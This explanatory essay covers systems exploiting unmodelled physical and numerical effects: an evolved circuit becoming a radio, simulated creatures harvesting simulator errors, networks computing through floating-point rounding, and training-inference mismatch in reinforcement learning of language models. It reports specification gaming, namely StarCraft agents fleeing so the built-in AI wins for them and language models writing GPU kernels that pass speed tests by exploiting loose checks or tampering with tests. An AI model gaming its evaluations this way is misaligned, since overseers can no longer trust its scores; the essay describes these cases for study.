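Bird and Layzell identify three properties that the radio and the ear share: both exist in the physical world, their parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They argue that a simulation cannot offer the same freedom. A programmer must specify how each stimulus changes the state of a simulated sensor, and can include only the effects that seem relevant, or the computation would become too large. The possible interactions are therefore fixed before the search begins. A search might select a surprising one, but they do not count that as a novel sensor, which would have to respond to something the programmer had not included. They conclude that evolving such a sensor in simulation is practically impossible. Dharna and colleagues agree that the radio could only have arisen in a physical medium.

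To produce this radio, a simulator would have needed to model a changing electromagnetic field around the board, like the one from the PCs, and the behavior of transistors in unusual arrangements. Layzell had pointed out in 1998 that standard circuit simulators are optimized for conventional arrangements. The simulator would also have needed to treat the copper tracks as antennas with definite lengths and positions, and an open switch as a very large impedance instead of a break in the circuit.

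A computer can simulate all of these things. Salon describes how the engineer Derek Linden evolved antennas in one simulator, checked the best designs in a more accurate one and then built them. Someone who already knew about the radio could add a small varying voltage at the open switch, and a search might well make use of it. The difficulty is knowing what to add. The NOT gate worked in simulation after Layzell discovered the oscilloscope's role, but a programmer would have had little reason to include the oscilloscope beforehand. For the successful oscillators, even the researchers' best list of stray effects was not enough.

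The experiment therefore gives good support to the limited claim that a search in simulation will miss physical effects its programmers haven't thought of. Bird and Layzell go further and say that only unconstrained physical systems can construct novel sensors in the way nature does. Whether that is true depends on what counts as novel, because the board, like a simulation, followed fixed laws, and radio reception is an ordinary consequence of them. The board's advantage was that the search could use physical laws without anyone having to write them down.

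*Evolution in Virtual Worlds (2017)* argues that simulated organisms could also evolve sensors their designer had not programmed. The virtual world would need several kinds of physical phenomena, and components that link one kind to another. An organism that could already sense one kind might then evolve to detect a second through such a component. Bird and Layzell could reply that the programmer still supplied the phenomena and the link between them. But they later took a more cautious position in the 2003 paper with their colleagues, which calls it undecided and controversial whether pure computation can generate new basic elements of this sort.

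Their argument also assumes that programmers know what their simulations contain, which is often untrue. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s to swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and errors accumulated when parts moved quickly. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from the errors to travel at unrealistic speeds. In later work on simulated soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and they sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes propelled them.

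The free energy came from errors in how Sims's program approximated the laws of motion, and he had not listed it as a possible interaction. The radio similarly came from differences between real switches and ideal ones. However, the creatures gained only energy from the approximation errors, and no information about anything outside the simulation.

Some simulators learn their rules from data instead of having them written by a programmer. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. It could also extinguish fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. The researchers had given the player the simulating network's internal state as an input, which no ordinary player would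 have, but they had not specified what the player could do with it.

The closest software parallel to the radio comes from the combat game StarCraft II. Researchers were training agents to control small teams of soldiers, and the agents' rewards rose as expected. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. As with the radio, the system being trained was scored on results that something outside it produced. The agents could reach the built-in AI only because the researchers had run the training software on top of the full game, without considering how an agent might use that connection.

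## Linear neural networks that compute with rounding errors

Karl Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from errors in a program's approximation of the laws of motion. A neural network program also approximates a formula, because the computer rounds numbers. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by Jakob Foerster, describes a network that relied on this rounding to recognize handwritten digits. With exact arithmetic, the network would be equivalent to a much simpler one that does the task less well.

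### Why a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one

Each layer of a simple neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, called biases. Between layers, the network normally applies an *activation function*, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A *deep linear network* has several layers but no activation functions.

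Suppose that a network has two layers without biases, with matrices A and B.

| | First layer, A | Second layer, B | Product, BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom row | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 7 |

For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives (3, 1) and the second turns this into (3, 10). The single matrix BA also gives (3, 10), and it matches the two layers for every other input. Any number of layers can be combined in this way into one matrix and one list of biases. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) concludes that depth gives a linear network no extra expressive power, although it changes how the network learns.

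A single linear layer cannot compute even the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and otherwise 0. For inputs x and y, the layer's output has the form mx + ny + b. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore add up to m + n + 2b, and so do the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For exclusive or, the first pair should add up to 0 and the second to 2.

### Numbers too small to store

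The smallest positive number that single precision can store at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between 0 and 2⁻¹²⁶ is about eight million times as wide as the gap just above it. The floating-point standard fills the wide gap with *denormal numbers*, which have fewer significant digits. Some systems have a *flush-to-zero* setting that disables denormal numbers, and when it is on, any result in the gap becomes 0. *Underflow* is the loss of accuracy when a result is too small for the format.

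In an example adapted from OpenAI's post, a program adds 2.5s and −1.75s, where s is 2⁻¹²⁶, and then multiplies the sum by 2¹²⁶. The machine flushes the sum, 0.75s, to 0, so the result is 0. If the program instead multiplies both numbers by 2¹²⁶ before adding them, it computes 2.5 − 1.75 and gets 0.75. With denormals on, the machine can store 0.75s exactly, and both methods give 0.75.

Rounding an addition in single precision causes a relative error of at most about 1 in 17 million. Flushing a nonzero number to zero causes a relative error of 100 percent, which is enough to change what a network can compute. Suppose a program halves x + y, multiplies the result by 2⁻¹²⁶ and then by 2¹²⁶ to get h, and outputs x + y − 2h. In exact arithmetic h is half of x + y, so the output is always 0, but with flush-to-zero the program computes the exclusive or of x and y when each is 0 or 1.

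| x | y | Half of x + y | h with flush-to-zero | Output x + y − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value 0.5 becomes 0 because half of 2⁻¹²⁶ lies in the gap, while 1 is unchanged because 2⁻¹²⁶ lies outside it. Flushing therefore works like an activation function that replaces small values with 0 and leaves large ones alone.

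### Training a network to use underflow

Foerster used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network took 784 numbers as input. It had two hidden layers of 512 values each and ten outputs, one for each digit. Because it had no activation functions, its weights and biases, about 670,000 in total, would reduce in exact arithmetic to a single layer with 7,850.

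The program divided the first layer's results by 2¹²⁵, which kept the hidden values close to the smallest normal number, and multiplied the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. Any value that would have been smaller than 0.5 without the scaling now fell into the gap around zero.

Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, could not make use of the rounding errors because it works from the network's formulas. The formula for dividing by 2¹²⁵ has the same slope everywhere, but the actual operation is flat around zero and jumps at each end of the flat stretch.

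Foerster instead used *evolution strategies*, which estimate a gradient from scores alone. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the basic method. The program makes N copies of the current parameters θ, adds a different random change σvᵢ to each, and measures the score f of every copy. It then estimates the gradient as

(1 / σN) × [ f(θ + σv₁) v₁ + … + f(θ + σv_N) v_N ].

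Changes that lead to high scores get more weight, so the next update moves the parameters in their direction. The method never differentiates f, which can contain jumps. Each score comes from running the network, so it includes the effects of underflow.

Trained with backpropagation, the deep linear network correctly classified 94 percent of the training images and 92 percent of the test images. Trained with evolution strategies and tiny hidden values, it exceeded 99 percent on the training images and reached 96.7 percent on the test images.

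This comparison changes both the training method and the arithmetic. A better training method could explain some of the gain, but it could not make a truly linear network outperform the best single linear layer. Running the finished network with denormals on would have been a more direct check, but OpenAI reports no such test.

### The same weights under another setting

The experiment depended on how TensorFlow, the software library that ran the network, treated denormals. The GPU and NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library kept these tiny numbers by default, but TensorFlow compiled its own operations to flush them to zero. The flushing therefore happened in the steps around the matrix multiplications, such as adding biases and rescaling.

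On a machine that keeps denormals throughout, the same weights would define a different function. Near 2⁻¹²⁶, denormals are spaced 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart, so the hidden values would keep almost all their digits and the network would behave very much like a single linear layer. It would probably do worse than a network trained to be linear, because evolution strategies tuned the weights to work with denormals flushed to zero. A new release of the library could have the same effect if it compiled the bias addition differently.

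The proof that a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer holds for real numbers. Foerster's program used floating-point numbers, so the proof would have given a wrong prediction of what the program could learn. The same difference between real and floating-point arithmetic has made some formal guarantees about networks' behavior unreliable.

Foerster suggested extending the idea to language modeling and to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Sarkar and colleagues, with Foerster among the senior authors, later did both. They trained a recurrent language model that uses only 8-bit integers and has no activation functions. Its nonlinearity comes from *saturation*. An 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, so 100 + 100 gives 127. With a population of up to about a million variants per update, the model reached a test score of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower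 is better), compared with 3.58 for a conventional single-precision model trained with backpropagation. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of saturation. The designers knew about saturation and built the model around it, so it was no longer an unmodeled property.

### An activation function made of multiplications

Underflow is an extreme case, but ordinary rounding can also supply the nonlinearity. In *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), Tom Murphy VII built activation functions using only additions and multiplications by constants. The paper reports real experiments, though it is full of jokes and appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, a volume of humorous computer science papers.

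Murphy worked in half precision, where rounding errors are larger than in single or double precision. Adding 128 to a number and then subtracting 128, which would cancel out in exact arithmetic, can change the number because half-precision values just above 128 are 0.125 apart. For example, 0.3 becomes 128.25 after the addition and 0.25 after the subtraction. The graph of output against input is a staircase, and its flat steps make it a poor activation function for gradient descent.

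He got a better one by multiplying a number by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then by about 1.323 to restore the scale. In exact arithmetic, this is the same as multiplying once by 1.036535. In half precision, each product rounds up or down depending on its value, and the errors accumulate. For example, after the 500 multiplications, an input of 1 shrinks to about 0.756 instead of 0.783. The resulting graph zigzags, with sloping segments that training can use.

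Murphy could train with backpropagation because he supplied the function's slope himself. Half precision has only 65,536 values, so he calculated the function for all of them, smoothed the result and stored its slopes in a table. Training entirely in half precision worked badly, so he kept the weights in single precision during training but rounded to half precision after every operation when calculating the network's output.

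He tested the function on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories) and chess positions. For chess, he measured how often the network agreed with the program Stockfish about which side was ahead.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a standard activation function (leaky ReLU) | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| With the 501 multiplications | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
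| With no activation function | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| The 501-multiplication network, collapsed into one exact linear layer | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |

The last row provides the kind of check that is missing from the OpenAI experiment. Murphy took the trained network, multiplied out its layers as if the arithmetic were exact, and ran the single layer that resulted. The two are mathematically equivalent, yet accuracy on MNIST fell from 97 to 39 percent. The trained network clearly depended on rounding. (The absolute figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because Murphy used a different architecture and his own training software.)

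Many compilers have a "fast math" option that lets them rearrange arithmetic as if it were exact. With this option on, a compiler could replace the 501 multiplications with one and remove the nonlinearity, so Murphy's method requires the option to be off.

He also built the function x − 4096 − x + 4096, which is always 0 in exact arithmetic, but in half precision its graph is a square wave. He combined many such functions to design a pseudorandom number generator that passed a standard suite of 106 statistical tests.

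### What floating-point networks can compute

*Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) later showed that networks with ReLU or step activations can approximate arbitrary functions when all their numbers and operations are floating-point. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first work to do so.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network outputs exactly the function's value, rounded to a floating-point number, for every input the format can represent. An exact match is possible because there are only finitely many such inputs. The result holds for most common activation functions and for networks with no activation function.

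The proof works because rounding can merge many different numbers into one. Hwang and colleagues chain rounded operations to send every input up to a chosen threshold to one value and every larger input to another. They combine these thresholds to pick out any range of inputs, then any set of inputs, and finally to reproduce any function. A program that uses only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants, with no loops or branches, can therefore reproduce any floating-point program that always halts, as long as the inputs are finite.

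The number format includes denormals, so turning off flush-to-zero would remove the effect Foerster used. A network without activation functions could still compute nonlinear functions through ordinary rounding.

Hwang and colleagues assumed that the machine adds numbers from left to right, which GPUs often do not. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, removed this assumption and also allowed small errors in how software calculates the activation function. They proved that exact representation is still possible for many common activation functions. This requires that the first layer be able to give different results for any two different inputs, a condition that correctly rounded cosine fails in several number formats. The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists for a given order of addition,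 but it does not guarantee that one set of weights computes the same function in every order.

Rounding can also make a network's calculated gradient inconsistent with its output. In exact arithmetic, the function a network computes determines its gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in the input. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point network can give almost any chosen outputs along with almost any chosen gradients. For example, a network could do its task correctly while the software calculates a gradient of zero for every input, so a researcher could not use the gradients to find out what the network responds to.

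### Whether ordinary training finds these effects

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In both experiments, the researcher already knew about the effect and set up the network to use it. Foerster scaled the hidden values down by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁷ and chose a training method that could respond to underflow. Murphy designed the activation function and supplied its slopes. Ordinary networks have a better source of nonlinearity in the usual activation functions, but both researchers left those out, so rounding was the only source available.

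Murphy saw a hint that deep networks may make some use of rounding without such help, but his result doesn't show that training exploited it. His MNIST network with no activation function scored 81.96 percent, while the mathematically equivalent single layer scored 81.98 percent. The single layer did better by two of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and rounding can be expected to change a few answers.

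Ordinary training could come closer to these conditions as networks use less precise formats. In half precision, the largest relative error from rounding to the nearest normal number is 1 in 2,048, about 8,000 times as large as in single precision. The theorems of Park, Hwang and colleagues also cover 8-bit formats. The training method also matters. Sarkar and colleagues point out that evolution strategies can optimize a model directly in the number format it will use after training, so any rounding effect in that format can influence the score. Reinforcement learning of language models falls between ordinary training and evolution strategies, because it calculates gradients from formulas but its rewards depend on text that the running program generates.

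## Reinforcement learning that follows numerical errors in its training software

Most systems that train language models by reinforcement learning run the model in two programs. One generates answers, and the other calculates how to change the weights. Both load the same weights but round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Researchers call this gap the *training-inference mismatch*, and several groups have found that it can ruin a training run. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) wrote that the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts" in the training program.

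### Why training uses two programs

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A typical training step on mathematics problems goes as follows.

1. The inference program generates several answers to each problem.
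2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward for the problem from each answer's reward. The result, called the *advantage*, is positive for answers that did better than average.
4. The training program reads each answer, computes the probability of every token in it, and adjusts the weights to make tokens from answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from the other answers less likely.
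5. The training program copies the new weights to the inference program.

A single program could do both jobs, but not efficiently. Each token depends on the ones before it, so generating an answer takes thousands of small steps. Developers optimize inference programs such as vLLM to run these steps quickly for many answers at once, and leave out the calculation of gradients. The training program starts from finished answers, so it can process all positions in an answer together, but it also has to work backwards through the network to calculate the gradients.

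The two programs may use different kernels, add numbers in different orders or store them in different formats, all of which can affect rounding. The effect can be especially large in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each token to the few experts it rates highest. If two experts have nearly equal ratings, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding alone explains the many small disagreements between the two programs, while different choices of expert greatly amplify the rare large ones.

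For a token that the inference program has written, the gap is

δ = log p_train − log p_infer,

where both programs use the same weights and the same preceding text. Zhong and colleagues give an example from the model Qwen3-8B, which wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers" while solving a competition problem. The two programs gave most of these words nearly the same probability. After "states", however, the inference program rated "that" the most likely token, while the training program gave a colon and a line break a probability of 56 percent. In a smaller model the average gap was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1, which means that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

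Small gaps also add up over a long answer. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured an average log-probability difference of 0.00065 per token in a model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. The difference adds up to 3.65 over a whole answer, so the inference program typically assigned its own answer about 38 times the probability that the training program did.

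The usual update formula averages R × ∇ log p(y), where R is the reward for answer y. This average equals the gradient of the expected reward if the answers are drawn from the same p. With two programs, the answers come from p_infer but the gradient is of log p_train, so the update is biased.

### A training run with the gap removed

Zhong and colleagues wrote an inference program, VeXact, whose probabilities are bitwise identical to those of the training program. Both programs use the same model implementation and the same kernels, which add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch size. They then compared training with VeXact to training with vLLM, keeping everything else the same. The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch of answers.

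| Mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Training reward | Score on a 2024 mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. Since the two runs differed only in their numerics, this is strong evidence that the gap alone can make training fail. The experiments were mostly on mathematics problems. Smaller runs with other random seeds, another set of problems and a Llama model also stayed stable with VeXact.

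The smaller runs used GRPO, a common method that makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the weights differ from those that produced the answers, so GRPO compares each token's current probability with its old one. The training program can recompute the old probability, or the inference program can record it when it generates the answer. With VeXact, these two values are equal, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

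In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual statistic for how far a model has moved from its old version looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The statistic averages over all tokens, which hid that the gap was distorting updates for good and bad answers differently.

Using the recorded probabilities should have avoided this distortion, so Zhong and colleagues needed another explanation for the second failure. They proposed that the optimizer improves its objective through rounding errors in the training program, and that these improvements disappear when the inference program runs the new weights. To test this, they checked whether each update moved the probabilities of earlier tokens in the intended direction, up for a positive advantage and down for a negative one. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems,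 the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none when using VeXact.

### Whether the optimizer exploits the errors

The 17.3 percent figure shows that many updates did not have their intended effect, but it covers only ten steps of one small model and does not show that the errors helped the optimization. Thompson's genetic algorithm kept circuits that used the physics of the chip because they scored higher. In these language-model runs, by contrast, the reward depends on text from the inference program, so errors in the training program cannot raise it directly, and the reward fell. This also differs from reward hacking, such as when AI-written GPU programs pass their tests by exploiting loose precision checks.

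Training could still be said to exploit rounding errors if they raised the objective that the training program calculates without improving the answers. To establish this, an experiment would have to show that the objective rises in the training program but not in the inference program, and that rounding errors account for the difference. The optimizer is poorly suited to finding such errors, since its gradients come from formulas that treat arithmetic as exact.

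Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that involves no exploitation. Let g be the gradient of the training program's log-probability for the token just written, and let R be the reward. The average update at that position is then

average of R × g = (average of R) × (average of g) + Cov(R, g),

with all averages over tokens from the inference program. The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The other term is called *drift*. When the two programs agree, the average of g is exactly zero and the drift vanishes.

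Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and every answer earns a reward of 1. The training program gives the first token a probability of 0.5, but a numerical error in the inference program raises this to 0.6. Each update makes the token just written more likely. Because the first token is written 60 percent of the time, its probability in the training program moves toward 0.6. The training program then copies its weights to the inference program. If the error always multiplies the first token's odds by 1.5, the inference program now gives that token a probability of about 0.69, and the next updates move toward that value. As this repeats, the model comes to strongly prefer the first token, even though both tokens earn the same reward.

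Marek and Ryabinin found evidence for this by perturbing the inference program's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, which make the average reward, and so the drift, large. It was most stable when they subtracted the average reward for each problem. Subtracting it reduces drift but does not remove it, because some partly written answers are more likely than others to end up correct. They then removed the drift by subtracting the average of g from every token's gradient, a method they call *score centering*. With heavily compressed inference weights, score centering alone matched or outperformed the usual corrections on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

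The rewards affect drift only through their average, so drift carries no information about which answers succeeded. An optimizer that follows it does not select weights for any benefit they bring. The evidence is therefore better described as an optimizer being misled by numerical errors than as one exploiting them.

Training could still exploit rounding errors through the covariance term. If a change in the weights led to better answers only because of how the inference program rounds, those answers would earn more reward, and training would reinforce the change. One sign would be a gain in reward that disappears when a different inference program runs the same weights. The failed runs are not evidence of this, because their reward went down.

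### Number format or the state of the optimization

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the number format. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.008. FP16, the half-precision format in Murphy's experiments, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. It can store a number as close to 1 as about 1.001, but nothing much above 65,000. When both programs used FP16, the gap over a whole answer was about 24 times smaller.

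They tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100 percent on these problems. In BF16, standard GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. In FP16, the model reached about 99 percent even with a basic training method. The starting model had scored about equally well in both formats, so the benefit came from better agreement between the programs rather than better arithmetic in each answer.

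In *Beyond Precision*, by contrast, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 run had. In their BF16 experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, the gap began to grow sharply at about step 300, when accuracy fell and the gradients were becoming noisier. Making each update ten times smaller kept the gap small, which should not have happened if the gap were simply a fixed property of the two programs. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that training moved the weights into a region where small numerical errors have large consequences.

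The experiment shows that the course of training affects the gap, but it does not show whether the growing gap or the worsening updates came first. A growing gap makes updates worse, and worse updates may in turn increase the gap, as in the feedback loop that Marek and Ryabinin describe. Smaller updates would slow this loop in either case.

Zhang and colleagues also identified a warning sign, a jump in answer length. At about step 100, the average answer grew from around 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length multiplies this upper limit by nine. Their remedy is to start halving the size of the updates after the jump. It worked best to start at about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurred, but they derived this rule from only two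 models.

The two papers used different models and data. Their results are compatible if the number format sets the size of individual errors and the course of training determines how much they grow. But the FP16 collapse is evidence against Qi and colleagues' claim that precision is the root cause, as is a later experiment that restored stability while still using BF16.

### Where rounding happens and which way updates push

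Ke and colleagues began that experiment with compilation. A compiler can combine several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results in 32 bits and rounds to BF16 only at the end. Without compilation, each operation runs in its own kernel and rounds its result to BF16 before passing it on. Ke and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with every combination of compiled and uncompiled code.

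| | Training program compiled | Training program not compiled |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference program compiled** | Stable | Collapsed |
| **Inference program not compiled** | Collapsed | Stable |

When the training program was not compiled, turning off compilation in the inference program too restored stability even though it caused more rounding, so agreement between the programs mattered more than precision.

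They next changed where the training program rounds in three parts of the network, leaving the inference program unchanged. The most important part was the one that encodes each token's position by rotating lists of numbers. Aligning the rounding there alone prevented collapse in all four models they trained, but it reduced the average gap by only 3 to 22 percent in the three models they measured. A fully matched setup was also stable. Most of the average gap therefore did no visible harm in these runs. Ke and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors elsewhere. All four models belong to the Qwen family, and the training data were mathematics problems.

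Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, look at the direction of the updates instead. When the training program gives a token a lower probability than the inference program does, an update from a bad answer lowers that probability further and widens the gap, while an update from a good answer raises it and narrows the gap. The effects are reversed when the training program gives the higher probability. An update therefore tends to widen the gap whenever δ and the advantage have the same sign.

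This analysis treats the inference program as fixed during an update, but that program also receives the new weights, so the gap afterwards depends on how both programs respond. Updates for different tokens also interfere with one another. Li and colleagues therefore use the rule to describe large groups of tokens, not to predict what will happen to each one.

The researchers tested this in runs where both programs used 4-bit arithmetic. At first, the two kinds of gap-widening update were about equally common in a 4-billion-parameter model. Before the collapse, updates that lowered an already low probability outweighed the others by 2.3 to 1. At least 83 percent of tokens still had a gap smaller than 0.05, so the average gap was a poor warning sign. The tokens with the largest gaps of this kind were bunched together, with about a quarter of them in 5 percent of the 64-token stretches they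 examined.

By the end of a run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training program gave 5% of tokens less than 1/50,000 of the probability that the inference program gave them. Qi and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch before their runs collapsed, with one program's probability for some tokens approaching 1 while the other's approached 0. Ordinary training to make bad answers less likely can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the optimizer is exploiting numerical errors.

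Li and colleagues built a method called TRIAGE on this analysis. It weakens updates that widen the gap in the stretches where such tokens cluster. Later in training, it also raises probabilities that have fallen too far in good answers. On five mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 percent after 4-bit training with TRIAGE and 58.3 percent after BF16 training. The larger model averaged 71.0 percent with TRIAGE and 72.4 percent with BF16.

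### Which program is the policy

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, here the probabilities of the next token. The training program and the inference program each have their own policy. Most corrections are meant to improve the training program's policy, but users receive text from the inference program. Weights that are best for one program need not be best for the other, and Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss the *deployment gap*.

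Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, proposed judging each update by whether it improves the inference program. If J is the expected reward, π the training policy and μ the inference policy, the improvement is

J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(π_new) − J(μ_old)] + [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)].

The first bracket is what the update achieves in the training program, compared with the policy that wrote the answers. The second is what changes when the new weights move to the inference program. Their method estimates the second bracket from the probabilities in the two programs and restores the previous weights if the estimate is too unfavorable. In tests with 8-bit inference on two small models, the method had the best average performance of those they compared.

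*Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) treats the inference policy as the one being trained from the start. On this view, correcting the answers to suit the training program would solve the wrong problem, because the answers already come from the right policy. The error is in the gradient, which the training program computes. The inference program cannot calculate its own gradient, so the system needs a better estimate of it.

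Their method records the values that pass between layers when the inference program writes an answer. When the training program processes that answer, it substitutes these values for its own but calculates the gradient with its own formulas. They prove that score centering, which has a different justification, is equivalent to substituting only the recorded outputs of the last layer.

To check that replay improves the gradient, they ran the inference program with a fixed random disturbance in its weights, which let them calculate the true inference gradient. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each method's gradient matched the true one in direction, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In the first layer, the similarity was 0.76 with full replay and 0.43 with score centering.

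The advantage in training was less consistent. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a 4-billion-parameter model with compressed inference solved 55.9 percent of test puzzles when trained with replay and a rule that gives less weight to tokens for which the two programs' internal values differ greatly. With score centering, it solved 45.6 percent. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, replay needed the same rule to avoid collapse and only matched score centering, which reached that level sooner.

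This change of target also affects what counts as exploitation, because if the inference program is the policy, adapting to its rounding is part of doing the job well. An update that follows the policy's gradient more closely could also fit the weights more tightly to that program's numerical behavior. Training would then resemble Thompson's experiment more than the failed runs do, and the resulting weights might do worse in another program or on another chip.

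### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The most common correction uses *importance weights*. The training program multiplies each token's contribution by e^δ, the ratio of its own probability to the inference program's, so tokens that the inference program writes too often count for less. On average, this removes the bias in the choice of each next token, but a single token with an enormous ratio can dominate an update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that exact weights made their upper bound on random error in the gradient more than twenty times as large as with no weights. Practical methods therefore cap the weights or discard tokens or answers with extreme ratios, which brings back some of the bias.

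The remedies act at different stages, from the rounding itself to the updates that follow from it.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same kernels in both programs | Removes the numerical gap | Slower kernels and much engineering work; does not help if the answers come from older weights |
| FP16 in both programs | Makes rounding errors smaller | No loss of speed, but a narrower range of numbers; did not prevent collapse in the test by Zhang and colleagues |
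| 32-bit inference with BF16 training | Makes rounding errors smaller in one program | Generation nearly three times slower |
| Aligned rounding | Removes some harmful disagreements | 1 to 2 percent more training computation for the position step, 5 to 11 percent for all three parts; engineers must inspect each architecture |
| Capped importance weights | Reduce bias in the updates | About 25 percent more training computation in common versions; some bias remains |
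| Smaller updates | Slow the growth of the gap | Slower learning if applied too early |
| Score centering | Cancels drift | The inference program must record probabilities for its likeliest tokens, 128 per position in the standard version |
| TRIAGE | Weakens updates that widen the gap | 0.84 percent more time per update; several thresholds to set |
| Sampler Replay | Brings the gradient closer to the inference program's | Up to 370 GiB of stored values per batch in the Sokoban runs, though with little effect on total time |

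Importance weights have had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues combined capped weights with a rule that discards answers whose total gap is too large, and this nearly matched the performance of VeXact. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions, and only capped weights on individual tokens prevented collapse. In Li and colleagues' 4-bit experiments, capped weights delayed the smaller model's collapse but did not prevent it. The larger model completed its training but averaged 63.2 percent on the tests, below the 65.9 percent that an uncorrected run reached before it collapsed.

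Of these remedies, only matching the two programs exactly removes the numerical gap, but it rules out much of what makes generation fast. In the same experiments, 4-bit arithmetic with TRIAGE generated text up to 2.3 times as fast as BF16 and made the whole training process up to 1.3 times as fast. Developers therefore have a reason to accept a gap and correct for it.

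## AI-written GPU programs that exploit precision and timing checks

Language models now write some of the GPU programs, called kernels, that neural networks run on. Developers train and test the models on this task automatically by running each program on a real GPU and measuring its speed. Models have repeatedly earned high scores with programs that were no faster than the original or gave wrong answers. Some of these programs exploited how GPUs round numbers or schedule work, and others tampered with the test.

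### A reference answer, a tolerance and a stopwatch

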